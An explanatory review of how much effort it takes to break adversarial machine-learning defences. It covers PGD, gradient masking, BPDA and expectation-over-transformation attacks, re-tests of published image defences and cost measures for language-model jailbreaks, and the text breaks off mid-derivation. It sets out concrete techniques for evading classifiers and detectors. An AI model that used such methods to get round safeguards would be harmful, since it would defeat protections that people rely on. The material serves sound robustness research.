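# How much effort it takes to break adversarial defences, and whether authors should attack their own

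## What counts as breaking a defence, and how effort is measured

An adversarial defence is a change to a machine-learning model, or to the system around it, that its designers claim will make deliberate attacks fail. These attacks range from photographs altered so that a classifier mislabels them to prompts worded so that a chatbot gives help it should refuse. Researchers have proposed such defences for more than a decade, and other researchers have broken many of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) judged in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defence against altered inputs soon turn out to be wrong. How much work those breaks took bears on whether the designers should have found them before publishing. Both questions depend on what counts as a break and what counts as work.

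### An image classifier under attack

A program that sorts photographs into categories reads the pixel values, combines them through many layers of arithmetic and returns a score for each category. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers to lower its loss, which is large when the right category scores badly. An attacker can use the same calculus as training, but keep those internal numbers fixed and work out how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one per pixel.

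An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made one by moving every pixel of a photograph a small step in the direction that raised the loss. The step was about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, but it changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave the picture. They explained the effect as small changes to many inputs adding up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ can shift the output by $\epsilon m n$. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so the shift can be large even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

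Whether a trick like this counts against a defence depends on the defence's threat model, the stated limits on what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- **Goal.** The attacker may want any wrong answer, or a particular one. Someone attacking a malware detector wants malicious files to pass as harmless and has no use for the opposite mistake.
- **Capability.** For images, the usual limit is that the altered picture $x'$ must lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ distance, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes.
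- **Knowledge.** A white-box attacker has the model's full design and parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and sometimes cannot do even that freely.

Because designs leak, security engineers normally assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even if the model's parameters stay private. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't learn it by querying the model.

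A break is a demonstration, within the stated threat model, that a defence is much weaker than reported. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5. Fooling it with small $\ell_\infty$ changes that exceed that limit would be useful research but not a break, because the claim doesn't cover those changes. An attack can break a defence without defeating it completely. For example, lowering accuracy under attack from a reported 99% to 80% is a break because it shows that the original figure was wrong.

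The figure in question is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly while under attack. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$ and a classifier $f$, it is

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x_i,x')\le\epsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x')=y_i\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the minimum runs over every change the threat model allows, so an image counts as correct only if no allowed change fools the model. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may move by up to eight brightness levels either way, there are about $17^{3072}$ candidates, too many to check. Random sampling is likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in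 a billion. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that survive it. An image that survives only because the attack was weak still counts as correct, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack of this sort is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the usual test for defences. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it works as follows.

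1. Start from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel by a small step $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, then see whether the label has changed. If it has not, try again from another random point.

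In symbols, with $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t}L(\theta,x_t,y))\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss; "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. A classifier they trained on images produced by PGD kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, against the strongest attack they tested.

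An attack takes little compute to run once it is written. Carlini and colleagues estimate that white-box attacks at a common setting for $\epsilon$ usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

### Why a masked model looks safe

PGD uses the gradient to find pixel changes that raise the loss. Suppose a designer adds a stage that rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classification. Brightening a pixel slightly usually leaves it at the same level after rounding, so the loss doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD never moves from its starting point. The designer records that a strong attack failed on nearly every image and reports a robust accuracy close to the ordinary accuracy. But a small change can still move a pixel near a rounding boundary to the next level, and changing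 the right pixels together still changes the label.

In gradient masking, a defence hides or distorts the gradients that an attack follows, but the vulnerable inputs remain. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) described this kind of defence and a way round it. The attacker sends inputs to the target and trains a substitute model on the outputs. The attacker then computes adversarial examples on the substitute, where gradients are available, and tries them on the target. After 800 queries, these examples fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and one hosted by Google 89% of the time.

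Masking can arise without anybody intending it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined a classifier trained on images from a one-step attack. The same kind of attack caused errors on 26.6% of test images when computed on the classifier itself, but on 36.3% when computed on a different, undefended model and then applied to the classifier. An attacker with complete knowledge of a classifier should never do worse than one without it. Training had made the loss curve sharply around each image, so the slope at the image was a poor guide to the loss a little further away, and the one-step attack computed from that slope worked badly.

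Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed other symptoms. One-step attacks may beat many-step ones, random guessing may find adversarial examples that PGD missed, or an attacker who can change the picture without limit may still fail on some images. To get past a stage like the rounding, they run it as normal when computing the model's output but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough.

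Off-the-shelf PGD and PGD with that repair illustrate two ways of testing. A static evaluation uses only attacks, or stored attack inputs, that existed before the defence. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) complained that authors often reused an "adaptive" attack built for an older defence without changing it to suit the new one. They also held that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needs its own tuning. If they are right, most of the effort in breaking a defence is skilled human work.

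### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by the attacker, who is the user in a jailbreak and a third party working against the user in a prompt injection. Static evaluation of defences against these attacks usually means replaying a stored list of old malicious prompts.

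The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. A person or program has to judge each reply, which adds an error that image labels do not have. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked its automated judge against human experts and found that it had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks. The rate also leaves out effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that a success after one query counts the same as one that used the whole budget.

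### Units of effort

Researchers disagree about whether to measure effort at all. Nasr and colleagues state that they are studying only whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, and they give their attackers ample computing power. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors was never secure in the cryptographic sense. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, start from the classical idea of a work factor, the computation an adversary must spend to get in, and argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic opponents. The two positions suit different aims. One affordable break refutes an author's claim that a defence works, but a company that only wants to deter most criminals can tolerate a break that costs more than it yields.

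Researchers who do measure effort have no agreed unit. An early proposal, *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, treated a security breach as the equivalent of a mechanical failure, which would let engineers use the mathematics of reliability. That mathematics relies on running time, for which security needs a substitute. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* expected attacker effort to combine education, skill, experience, resources, processor time and working hours. Machine learning papers generally report one quantity at a time, and each omits part of the effort.

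Expert hours are the closest measure of what people usually mean by the effort of breaking a defence, but they depend heavily on who does the work and when counting starts. According to Carlini and colleagues, when Athalye and colleagues tested a batch of defences in 2018, they spent five times longer re-implementing them than attacking them. At that ratio, working code from the defences' authors would have cut the total time to about a sixth.

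Calendar time from publication to break is easy to look up but mostly reflects how much attention a defence received. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten preprints proposing defences, one set out to re-test old ones, so a defence may stand for two years because nobody tried to break it. Counting lines of code changed errs the other way, by making hard discoveries look trivial. The repair for the rounding stage takes a few lines, but the count doesn't measure how long it took to think of them.

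Measuring computation allows finer comparisons. Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic a processor performs, because the count does not depend on the attacker's hardware, as running time does. Against one open model with eight billion parameters, a gradient-based attack needed an average of about 504 trillion operations per prompt before half the requests had succeeded, while ready-made templates needed about 26 trillion. Both attacks were limited to ten steps, so counting steps would have hidden most of this roughly twentyfold difference. Operation counts leave out the thought that goes into devising an attack, and customers of commercial models pay by the word rather than by the operation.

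That customer may care more about the number of queries, since a provider can cap them or close a suspicious account. One well-known gradient-based attack on language models makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). But in a query count, a one-line prompt counts the same as a fifty-page one, and any work the attacker does on a substitute model is left out.

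Prize money shows what an organiser offered. Someone who claims the prize probably expected the work to cost less than that amount, though they may have accepted a higher cost if they also wanted the reputation. An unclaimed prize may mean that the defence is strong or that few good attackers entered.

### Finding an attack and using it

Much of the confusion between these units goes away once one separates two costs. Development effort, $D$, is the one-off work of finding an attack that beats a given defence. Running cost, $c$, is the computation, queries or money needed each time somebody uses the finished attack. For $n$ uses,

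$$\text{total}=D+n\cdot c.$$

When an attack succeeds only some of the time, $c$ has to include the failed attempts. *TRACE* (2026) calculates it by dividing the average spending per request by the attack success rate. It then divides the result by the same figure for the undefended model to show by what factor the defence increases $c$.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Breaking defence A takes an expert 40 hours at 100 dollars an hour, so $D$ is 4,000 dollars. Each attempt afterwards costs ten cents and one in five succeeds, so $c$ is 50 cents. Breaking defence B takes two hours, so $D$ is 200 dollars, but $c$ is 20 dollars of computation.

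| Successful uses | Total for A (dollars) | Total for B (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000.50 | 220 |
| 195 | 4,097.50 | 4,100 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 200,200 |

Defence A protects better against an attacker who wants one result, and B against one who wants thousands. Once the first attacker publishes the method, $D$ falls to almost nothing for everyone else and breaking A costs the next person 50 cents, so a figure in expert hours describes only the first attacker's effort.

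Smartcard testers already score the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, covers elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, sets out rating tables that call discovery "identification" and repetition "exploitation". More than four months of work earns 6 points under identification and 10 under exploitation, so that much time counts for more in repeating an attack than in discovering it.

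Published prices for jailbreaking language models should be read with the same care. Timm and colleagues report the cost in dollars of finding one universal jailbreak. Their hypothetical attacker draws candidates from a large pool, tries each on eight requests, drops the weak ones and confirms the rest on about a hundred. The price covers that search, which belongs to $D$. It excludes the work of assembling the pool and the software, both of which they assume the attacker already has.

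### What an unbroken defence shows

If a capable team attacks a defence for 100 hours and gives up, they have learned that $D$ exceeds 100 hours for them, with the methods they tried. It could be 101 hours or infinite. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, like the lifetime of a patient who is still alive when a trial ends. Averaging it with the times of successful breaks, as if the team had broken the defence at 100 hours, understates the effort.

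A long run of failed attacks can support a numerical bound on effort, but only for the kind of search that was run. If 1,000 random draws from a pool of attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand attacks in that pool work, and so that a random search would need more than 300 draws on average to find one. Timm and colleagues use this rule for two models on which they found no universal jailbreak, and put the cost of finding one by random search at more than 14,200 dollars in each area of misuse they tested. The bound applies only to random search through their pool, and a different approach could cost far less. The pool left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and on the weaker models an experienced attacker choosing combinations by hand found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random selection did.

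Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. No number of failed attacks can show this, so how much a robustness claim is worth depends on who tried to break the defence, how hard they tried and what they knew about its design. The people who built the defence are best placed to attack it early. The self-attack norm requires those who propose a defence to seriously try to break it and report the result.

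## Studies that re-tested many published image defences at once

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers published four studies in which they attacked a total of 41 defences built by others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested detectors, which try to flag altered images so that a system can reject them. Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested defences from leading machine learning conferences. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested defences that run extra optimisation on each incoming image. The results are four to nine years old, and nearly all of them concern small image classifiers.

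| Study | Defences | How the researchers chose them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | Every scheme in the first seven papers on detection | All evaded, one with much more difficulty |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | One conference's papers claiming white-box security without a proof | Six fully broken, one partly, two held |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | By hand, from three conferences | All broken, a few only partly |
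| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | Recent work that nobody had yet re-tested | All weaker than reported, four by more than half |

### Evading a detector

Carlini and Wagner began with a strong existing attack that was not designed to evade detectors, but six of the ten schemes still did much worse than their designers had reported. One of the six was a network that used the classifier's internal layers to detect tampering. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it, it caught 99% of the images made by two weak attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

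They then designed an attack for each detector. Each attack had to fool both the classifier and the detector, so they combined the two aims in a single loss and followed its gradient. They measured how much more they had to alter an image than when no detector was in place. Five detectors made no difference, three made a slight difference and two helped only on simple datasets.

One scheme detected altered images of handwritten digits by a statistical difference between them and real ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the picture, which is almost always blank in that dataset and which attacks tended to mark faintly. The difference vanished on colour photographs. Even on digits, Carlini and Wagner could evade the detector by limiting which features of the image they changed.

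The hardest detector to evade ran the network about 30 times, switching off random parts of it each time, and flagged any image on which the outputs varied. The first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of their images. They then chose several random sets of parts to switch off and searched for an image that fooled the network under all of them, which worked 98% of the time. On photographs, the changes had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but they were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

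### Approximating and averaging the gradient

In their slides, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. Nine of the papers claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. Seven of those nine relied on designs that masked the gradient, which the researchers got round mainly with two techniques.

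The simplest case of the first technique is the repair for a rounding stage described earlier, in which the attacker computes the gradient as if the stage did nothing. Athalye and colleagues generalised this and named it backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence passes each image through a preprocessor $g$ and then a classifier $f$. The preprocessor has no useful gradient, but its output looks much like its input. The attacker can then use

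$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker runs the image through the preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image. If a component changes its input substantially, the attacker replaces it with a smooth function that behaves similarly. As with the rounding stage, the attacker uses this substitute only on the backward pass, when the program computes the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that also using it on the forward pass, when the program computes the model's output, worked far less well and failed completely against one defence.

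Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The jumps between levels leave PGD with no gradient to follow. The designers wrote their own attack for these stepped inputs, and a model protected only by the encoding kept 50% accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%.

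The designers got their best result, 80%, by combining the encoding with adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images with their correct labels. BPDA cut this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reaches about 50%, so the encoding had made the model easier to attack. This is probably because the designers generated their training images with their own, weaker attack, which did not prepare the model for a stronger one.

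The other technique deals with defences that involve chance. If a defence alters each image at random, the gradient changes from one run to the next, and a step that helps under one random draw may hurt under another. The attacker can instead follow the gradient of the average output, which equals the average of the separate gradients. With $f(x;r)$ for the model's output under a random draw $r$, the estimate from $n$ draws is

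$$\bar{g}(x)=\frac{\nabla_x f(x;r_1)+\nabla_x f(x;r_2)+\dots+\nabla_x f(x;r_n)}{n}.$$

The attacker runs the model $n$ times at each step, averages the gradients and moves in the direction of the average. Athalye and three others had published this method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), the year before.

A hypothetical example shows why averaging helps. Suppose the random noise in one pixel's slope is normally distributed, with a standard deviation twice the size of the true slope. A single run then gives the right direction about 69% of the time, and the average of 40 runs gives it about 99.9% of the time. PGD needs only the direction for each pixel, so averaging 40 runs works almost as well as having the exact gradient.

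One ICLR defence randomly resized each image and added a random blank border before classification. Its designers had attacked it over a small, fixed set of these changes, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over fresh random changes at each step and reduced accuracy to zero, counting an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

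Of the seven defences that relied on masking, six ended at 9% accuracy or lower. The seventh, which replaced each image with the closest one that an image-generating network could produce, was only partly broken. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect search for the closest match would have left unchanged. The defence's search was imperfect and altered them, so the final attack worked only 45% of the time.

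Both defences that held used adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues. The designers of the other had already run a strong attack on it and reported only about 16% accuracy, at a limit on pixel changes where the first keeps more than 70%. A defence that survives a re-test was therefore measured honestly and well, but it may still be weak.

### ME-Net: averaging over random masks

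By 2020 both techniques were well known, and some designers had used them to test their own work. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested, shows how such a test can still go wrong. ME-Net deletes many of an image's pixels at random and estimates the missing ones from the rest. The designers trained a classifier on these reconstructions, hoping it would learn to ignore small changes.

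They then attacked ME-Net using PGD with BPDA, treating the deletion and reconstruction as if they did nothing on the backward pass. To allow for the randomness, they repeated the attack from several starting points. But each step used the gradient from a single random mask, and the mask changed between steps. Repeating the attack doesn't make these noisy gradients more accurate.

Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced this attack with 200 steps and got 35% accuracy, in line with the published result. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at every step, which reduced accuracy to 15%. A version of ME-Net that included adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. Each step of the stronger attack takes about 40 times as much computation, but the change to the method is small, and ME-Net's designers could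 have found it in the literature.

To find out why accuracy had not fallen further, Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and reconstruction stage and attacked the classifier alone, but they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently made the classifier slightly robust, as the designers had hoped, so 15% is probably close to the defence's true robust accuracy.

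### Asymmetrical adversarial training: correcting the loss

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected another of the thirteen defences, asymmetrical adversarial training, to survive. It adds one detector for each category to an ordinary classifier. The designers train the cat detector, for instance, to give real cats a high score and everything else a low score, even after an attacker has altered the image. In the version called the integrated classifier, the ordinary classifier assigns the image a category, and the system checks only that category's detector and rejects the image if the score is below a threshold.

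To get a picture of a cat through, an attacker has to make the classifier give a wrong answer, say "dog", and also make the dog detector accept the picture. The designers wrote an adaptive attack with this in mind. Writing $z_i$ for the classifier's score for category $i$, $h_i$ for that category's detector score and $y$ for the true category, they maximised

$$L(x',y)=\begin{cases}\max_{i\neq y} z_i(x')-z_y(x') & \text{while the classifier still answers } y,\\[4pt] \max_{i\neq y} h_i(x') & \text{once it gives another answer.}\end{cases}$$

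The fault is in the lower line, which raises the highest score among all the wrong categories' detectors, whichever category that is. In an invented example, the classifier now answers "dog", the dog detector gives −1, the truck detector gives 1 and the threshold is 2. The attack might improve the loss from 1 to 4 by raising the truck detector's score, but the system checks only the dog detector and still rejects the picture. The threat model also limits how much each pixel can change, so raising the truck detector's score leaves the attacker less room to raise the dog detector's.

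An obvious correction is to raise the score of whichever detector matches the classifier's current answer. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this because the answer might switch from "dog" to "truck" partway through, which would waste the work done on the dog detector. Instead they fixed a target category $t$ in advance and maximised

$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases} z_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') & \text{while this is below a small margin } \kappa,\\[4pt] h_t(x') & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

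The attack ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong categories and kept the best result for each image. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times lowered it by only about one more percentage point, which suggests the original attack had already broken most of the images that could be broken.

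The designers' second version drops the ordinary classifier and picks the category whose detector scores highest. The loss they used to attack it had a similar fault, because an attack could increase the loss by raising every detector's score equally, without changing the answer. Switching to a targeted loss cut this version's accuracy under attack from 55% to 37%.

### Defences that adapt at test time

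The nine defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested in 2022 run an optimisation for each new image, either to clean the image or to adjust the model, whereas most defences fix the model after training and run every image through it in the same way. This makes the nine technically harder to attack, because an attacker has to find a gradient through the whole optimisation, which may involve dozens of steps and some randomness.

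For each defence, Croce and colleagues compared the published accuracy with their own result and with the accuracy of the same model without the defence.

| What the defence does to each new image or to the model | Reported (%) | Re-tested (%) | Model alone (%) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the image's features through a differential equation | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects the network's internal signals | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
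| Alters the image to raise the loss summed over all labels | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Strengthens the model's first answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Makes the model's outputs agree on two modified copies | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Shifts the image until a second network rates it clean | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Lowers the score from a tampering detector | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Restores structure by comparison with other images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
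| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% in the second row when they repeated the designers' own test, for which the designers had reported 50%. That row also uses a smaller limit on pixel changes than the others. For the defence that compares images with one another, Croce and colleagues used batches of 50 images instead of 512 because their hardware was limited. The smaller batches may have weakened the defence.

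Five of the nine defences were added to a model that was already robust. None of the five improved it, and four made it slightly worse. The generative model is the strongest evidence for the defences, because it raised an unprotected classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%. However, it required 176 times as much computation, and the accuracy was less than half what its designers had claimed.

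Some of the overestimates came from how AutoAttack, a widely used package of automatic attacks, handles failure. When it fails on an image, it returns the original. Three sets of designers had run AutoAttack on the bare model and then fed the resulting images to the full defence. Because the bare models were robust, AutoAttack failed often, and most of the images in these tests were unaltered. When an attack failed, Croce and colleagues passed on the altered image instead of the original. For the differential-equation defence, they also used an attack that keeps raising the loss after the bare model's answer has changed, which AutoAttack is not designed to do. The defence's measured accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 60.9% on AutoAttack's images.

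### Two months for thirteen defences

None of the four studies logged the hours spent on each defence. The closest thing to a total is in the blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, where Carlini (2020) wrote that he, Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry had spent the previous two months breaking the thirteen defences.

Four people took two months to break thirteen defences, which averages four or five calendar days per defence. If all four had worked full time, they would have spent about 170 person-days, or 13 per defence. Carlini doesn't say what share of their time the project took, so the real figure could be well below that.

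In the same two months, the team also wrote up the whole process for each defence, including the ideas that failed, and contacted the designers. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results. The team often kept going long after a defence had broken in the sense used here. For example, one defence combined several models trained to disagree with each other, and its designers claimed 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size of PGD reduced this to 26%, which was already a break. Running the attack for 250 steps reduced it to 10%, repeating it three times reduced it to 7%, and a different kind of attack eliminated the remaining accuracy.

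The defences also differed in how much effort they took to break, which an average would hide. Stronger settings on an ordinary attack accounted for most of the success against the combined models. One reviewer of Tramèr and colleagues' paper asked how many of the thirteen defences had really needed a careful adaptive attack. At the other extreme, one defence used a deliberately jagged function inside the network, so that the gradient at any point was useless a tiny distance away. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, or about two million gradient computations per image. The adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0.16%. This attack took a great deal of computation to run, though it may have taken only modest effort to develop.

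The team also had advantages that would have reduced the time it needed. Its members were among the most experienced attackers in the field, and they had code for all thirteen defences. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten defences they tested from the written descriptions. In 2018, complete code existed for only four of the nine that Athalye and colleagues tested. Two months is a rough total for a well-equipped expert team, so it is a poor guide to how long an ordinary research group would need for one defence.

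In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had to develop BPDA before they could break several of their targets. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues found that the tools already in the literature were enough, and that the remaining problem was how people used them. Croce and colleagues also built their attacks from existing parts, though the most effective combination differed from one defence to the next. Some of the development effort in 2018 therefore made later breaks easier. Because the tools already existed, the designers of the later defences could have used them before publishing. One of the NeurIPS reviewers listed the lack of new techniques as a weakness of the 2020 paper, but it is probably the paper's most useful result for judging what designers could reasonably have found.

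### More adaptive attacks, but still broken defences

Designers became more willing to attack their own work. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of re-tested defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Carlini's post puts the 2020 figure at ten of thirteen papers.

The rise is probably real, but the three samples differ. Most of the 2017 papers were preprints, while every defence in the later two samples had passed review at a major conference, so stricter reviewing may explain some of the increase. The count also doesn't measure quality, since a paper with a half-hearted adaptive attack counts as much as one with a thorough attack.

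The quality of the attacks mattered more. ME-Net's designers had tried two further attacks tailored to their defence, and both did worse than PGD with BPDA. Similarly, for two of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested, the designers' adaptive attack was no stronger than one that ignored the defence. Extra knowledge should never make an attacker do worse, so such a result usually means the attack is flawed, but these designers took it as evidence of robustness.

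The kinds of mistake also stayed much the same. In his 2019 keynote talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini matched each round of broken defences since 2016 with something researchers had learned from it, such as how to choose an attack's loss. For 2019 he put only question marks. A year later he wrote that the thirteen defences had failed in basically the same ways as earlier ones, often by making gradients hard to follow. He was most worried that the papers argued at length that their defences avoided this problem.

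### What a chosen sample can show

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences in their 2020 study, but this can't be read as a 100% failure rate for defences in general, because they chose each one to illustrate a distinct idea. All thirteen had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. In the abstract of the paper's first version, they described the choice as "illustrative and pedagogical". Carlini estimated that the latest round of each conference had received between 50 and 100 submissions proposing defences. Nobody knows how many of the defences left out of the study would have survived.

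The choice of defences could bias the result in either direction. Another reviewer of Tramèr and colleagues' paper pointed out that the sample mostly left out adversarial training, the one approach that had held up in 2018. Including more of it would probably have left some defences unbroken. But when Tramèr and colleagues thought that two defences would fail in the same way, they kept only one, which removed some likely failures. They reported every defence they had originally selected, so they did not drop the ones that proved difficult, though they could still have chosen defences that looked breakable from the start. The paper's meta-review mentions concerns about selection before recommending acceptance.

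If thirteen defences were chosen at random and all of them broke, one could be 95% confident only that no more than about a fifth of all defences would hold. Without random selection, the data do not support even that bound.

Although the sample was hand-picked, it shows that peer review and an adaptive attack by the designers don't guarantee a sound result, because the defences in the ten papers that had both were still broken. The sample also covers many kinds of defence, so a single bad idea can't explain the failures.

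Of the four studies, the 2018 one gives the best estimate of how often published defences break, because it took nearly every eligible paper from one conference. Seven of its nine defences were at least partly broken. The 2017 and 2022 studies are the next best, since their authors chose defences mainly by date. Croce and colleagues also listed 14 defences of the same type that they did not test, mostly because others had already analysed them or because they appeared too late. Carlini gave a broader tally in a 2019 talk. He marked the defences at four venues from 2016 to 2018 as broken, those at ICLR 2018 as mostly broken and those at NeurIPS 2018 as partly broken, but did not say how many defences each label covers.

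Three of the four studies share an author, Carlini, so the breaks may have depended on unusual skill. The 2022 study also found every defence weaker than reported, and its six authors, from the University of Tübingen, DeepMind and Everyday Robots, had no part in the other three. But they were specialists too, and two of them, Croce and Matthias Hein, had written AutoAttack. The four studies therefore show what experts could do to published defences, but offer little evidence about how long a less practised attacker would have taken.

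## Records of single breaks, from an hour's work to months

Tramèr and colleagues spent two months on thirteen defences, but that time covered more than the attacks, so it gives little idea of how long one attack takes. Attackers recorded the time for a few single breaks. Carlini (2020) put one at two and a half hours in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, and added that each attack in the thirteen-defence study had taken about as long. If so, the attacks took only about 33 hours of those two months.

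### Two and a half hours on a honeypot

Shan and colleagues' honeypot defence sets a trap for attackers by training an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer when a small pattern is added to any picture. Attacks that follow the gradient tend to find this planted weakness, and the altered images then cause much the same activity inside the network as the pattern does. A detector compares that activity with a stored signature and rejects images that match too closely.

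One measure of such a detector is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a random altered image a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Shan and colleagues reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks. Their strongest adaptive attack lowered it to 0.76, but only with changes to the image 6.3 times larger than the usual limit.

Shan and colleagues gave Carlini early access to their code. His first attempt combined the classifier's loss and the detector's score in one formula, with a weight to balance them. A weight of 5 was too small and 10 was too large, but at 8 the detector's AUC fell to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

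A fixed weight wastes some of the allowed change, because the attack may go on lowering the detector's score after the image has already got past it. Carlini therefore worked on the classifier while it still gave the right answer and on the detector once it didn't, much as Tramèr and colleagues had done against asymmetrical adversarial training. The two gradients often pointed in nearly opposite directions, so each step undid the one before. To prevent this, he took the classifier's gradient $g_x$ and subtracted the part that lay along the detector's gradient $g_d$:

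$$g_x-\frac{g_x\cdot g_d}{\lVert g_d\rVert^2}\,g_d.$$

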